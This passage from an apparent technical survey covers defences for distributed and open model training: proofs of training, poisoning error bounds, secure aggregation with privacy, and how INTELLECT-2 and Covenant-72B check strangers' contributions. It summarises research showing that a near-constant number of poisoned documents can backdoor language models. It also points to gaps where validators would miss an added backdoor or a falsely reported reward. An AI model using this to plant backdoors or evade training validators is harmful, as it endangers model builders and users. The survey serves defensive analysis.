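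Liang and colleagues propose checking the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The length of training no longer affects how long the proof takes, but the proof covers only the texts that the auditor chose. Like the filters that test updates on trusted data, it therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

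### Honest arithmetic on false data

Boudou and colleagues point out that even a perfect proof of training doesn't show that the data are genuine. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the tenth can invent records that fit the value 10, commit to them and pass every check. With verification, a participant that could otherwise send anything can only poison its data, so the benefit of verification depends on how much less harm poisoned data can do.

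When honest participants' data differ, the answer may be that it does about as much. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that f participants with poisoned data can force an error of order

(f/n) · G²/μ,

where G² and μ are the heterogeneity bound and the curvature from before. Momentum with a trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order even if those f participants send arbitrary vectors. Critics of the arbitrary-vector model argue that it is largely fictitious, since a real participant sees little of what the others do. The theorem answers that defending against it costs no more, up to constant factors, than defending against poisoned data. It also implies that checking every calculation can't lower the order of this error.

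Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered bad examples spread across all participants. If b of each participant's m examples are bad, the error is of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one participant's data. Suppose 10% of all examples are bad, μ = 1, σ² = 1, and G² = 9.9 as in the hospital example. The error is then about 0.1 if the bad examples are spread evenly and about 1 if they fill the datasets of a tenth of the participants. Concentrating the bad examples does more harm here because honest participants differ from one another more than examples within one dataset do.

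Verification helps more with generalisation, which is how well a model does on data it wasn't trained on. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that participants draw new examples in every round, whereas Boudou and colleagues assume fixed datasets. For convex losses, T rounds with step size γ, and gradients no longer than C, their bounds on how far one honest example can shift the loss, mentioned in the opening section, are

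poisoned data: 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + f/(n − f)),

arbitrary updates: 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + √κ).

The bound for poisoned data applies to an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the group of n − f updates with the smallest variance in the group's most variable direction. In both bounds, the 1/((n − f)m) term shrinks as participants collect more examples, but the second term doesn't. The robustness coefficient κ is at least f/(n − 2f), so for 15 participants the second terms compare as follows.

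| Bad participants f | Poisoned data, f/(n − f) | Arbitrary updates, at least √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

Boudou and colleagues tested whether a real attack could produce this gap. They ran five rounds of gradient descent with 15 participants, one to seven of whom were attackers. Their arbitrary attack copied the best poisoning attack in the first round, then sent vectors that pushed the model further in the same direction while staying within the range that SMEA accepts. The trained model became much more sensitive to a single honest example than under the best poisoning attack, and the effect grew with the number of attackers. The error on new data showed the same gap. The training problem was built for their proof, with one example per participant, so the test shows that the gap exists but not how large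 it is with ordinary data.

An attacker may need very little data to poison a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. Because the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, the share of the training data that an attacker had to poison fell by roughly the same factor. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

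This was not a distributed setting, and no aggregation rule combined updates from separate participants, so the result doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need to defeat one. It does show that keeping the malicious share of the data small doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors. A proof of correct training wouldn't prevent them either, because the malicious documents would be part of the committed data.

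### When the server may not see the updates

Audits and robust rules both need individual updates, but updates can reveal the data behind them. In secure aggregation, participants therefore mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two thermometers read 19.4 and 20.6 degrees, and their owners secretly agree on the number 500. One owner adds it and sends 519.4, and the other subtracts it and sends −479.4. The server gets the correct sum of 40 without learning either reading. But it can no longer take a median or clip a report, and it can't distinguish a false report of 819.1 degrees from any other once it is masked. Participants can still attach proofs like RoFL's that their updates don't exceed a set length, but a false update within that limit also passes.

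Participants can also protect their data by adding noise to what they send. Differential privacy measures this protection with a parameter ε (unrelated to the share of bad data). Changing one example may change the probability of any message by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, assume a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about participants' data. Up to logarithmic factors, they proved that the error of any private and robust algorithm is at least of order

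d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

where d is the number of weights.

Privacy alone causes the first term. The last term is the heterogeneity floor described earlier, and it comes from hostile participants alone. The middle term appears only when the group wants both privacy and protection from hostile participants, because the noise added for privacy spreads out the honest updates and makes false ones harder to detect.

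How much this matters depends on the rule. If the noise has variance s² in every direction, its total variance is d·s². A rule whose squared error is κ times the total variance lets attackers exploit all of it. SMEA's error depends only on the variance in the most variable direction, which is s², so the factor d disappears. With a million weights and ten hostile participants, SMEA's middle term is 100,000 times smaller than the privacy term. For the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the proven bound on the middle term is ten times larger than the privacy term. But SMEA is slow to compute. With 100 participants, ten of them hostile, a direct search would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

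The lower bound applies only when privacy is very strict. With 100 participants and 1,000 examples each, ε must be below about 0.007. Allouah and colleagues also cite work showing that privacy and robustness support each other if the server is trusted and privacy is required only for the published model. The two conflict when participants must hide information from the same server that filters their updates.

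### How open training runs treat strangers

INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, avoids most of these problems because strangers never send gradients. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-2*) trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks. Strangers' machines ran the current model and sent back its attempted solutions, and a trusted cluster computed the updates. Generating the attempts took 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so strangers supplied about 82% of the computing power.

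A method called TOPLOC guards against contributors who save money by running a smaller or compressed model. While generating text, the contributor records fingerprints of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then feeds the finished text through the correct model and compares the values, allowing for small differences between graphics cards. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating because the validator can process the whole text at once instead of token by token. Validators check a random sample of the submissions. Producing the fingerprints slows contributors by about 1%.

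Other checks cover what the fingerprints miss. A fixed formula assigns the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones. A text must end at the maximum length or at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1, which prevents contributors from cutting texts short. Validators also look for signs that a smaller model chose the words. If a file fails, the system penalises the contributor and removes them from the run.

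These checks work well because the trainer supplies both the model and the problems, which leaves contributors little opportunity to poison the data. A gap seems to remain in programming tasks, where contributors' machines run the code that the model writes. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that reported rewards lie within set bounds, but no check that reruns the tests, so a contributor could apparently report a wrong program as correct.

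*Covenant-72B* describes a training run that accepts updates from strangers. Before sending an update, a peer takes 30 training steps on a total of about 12 million tokens. Repeating that work would take a validator as much computation as it took the peer, so the validator instead estimates whether the update is useful by measuring the loss on a few small batches before and after applying it. It tests some of the peers this way in each round and keeps a running ranking of them. It also runs a quicker check on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date.

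The validator also tests whether peers did their own work. Each peer is assigned data, and an honest update should improve the model more on those data than on others. If it improves the model more on random data, the peer gets a negative score. This discourages peers from copying one another, a tactic the mimic attack also uses. The highest-scoring peers' updates are scaled relative to their median length and then combined in a plain average. With about twenty contributors and updates of similar length, one hostile peer can contribute about 5% of the average in each round.

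This test gives much weaker assurance than recomputing the update. A peer could train on its assigned data and also add a backdoor, and the loss on ordinary text would hardly change. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own datacenters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the finished model scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Strangers' updates can produce a competitive model, but these scores don't show how well it would have withstood a determined attack.

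Other groups admit only participants they have approved in advance. *Covenant-72B* lists two such runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights and Psyche's Consilience with 40 billion.

| Run | Who may join | What participants send | What the organisers check | What participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | anyone with suitable hardware | generated solutions | model, problem choice and sampling | training cluster, validators and coordinating servers |
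| Covenant-72B | anyone with suitable hardware | compressed updates | effect on loss, use of assigned data, length | validator and the supplied data |
| Psyche Consilience | approved participants | updates | identity, before admission | organisers' choice of participants |

The share of hostile participants these systems need to withstand depends partly on the cost of joining. An attacker would need to control 100,000 phones to make up 1% of a network of ten million, while a single contributor makes up 5% of a run with twenty. Covenant-72B has twenty places and each peer uses eight graphics cards, so an attacker would need about 16 cards to take a tenth of the places. That is expensive for an individual but not for a company or a state, and an attacker with enough money to rent more cards could register a majority of the peers.
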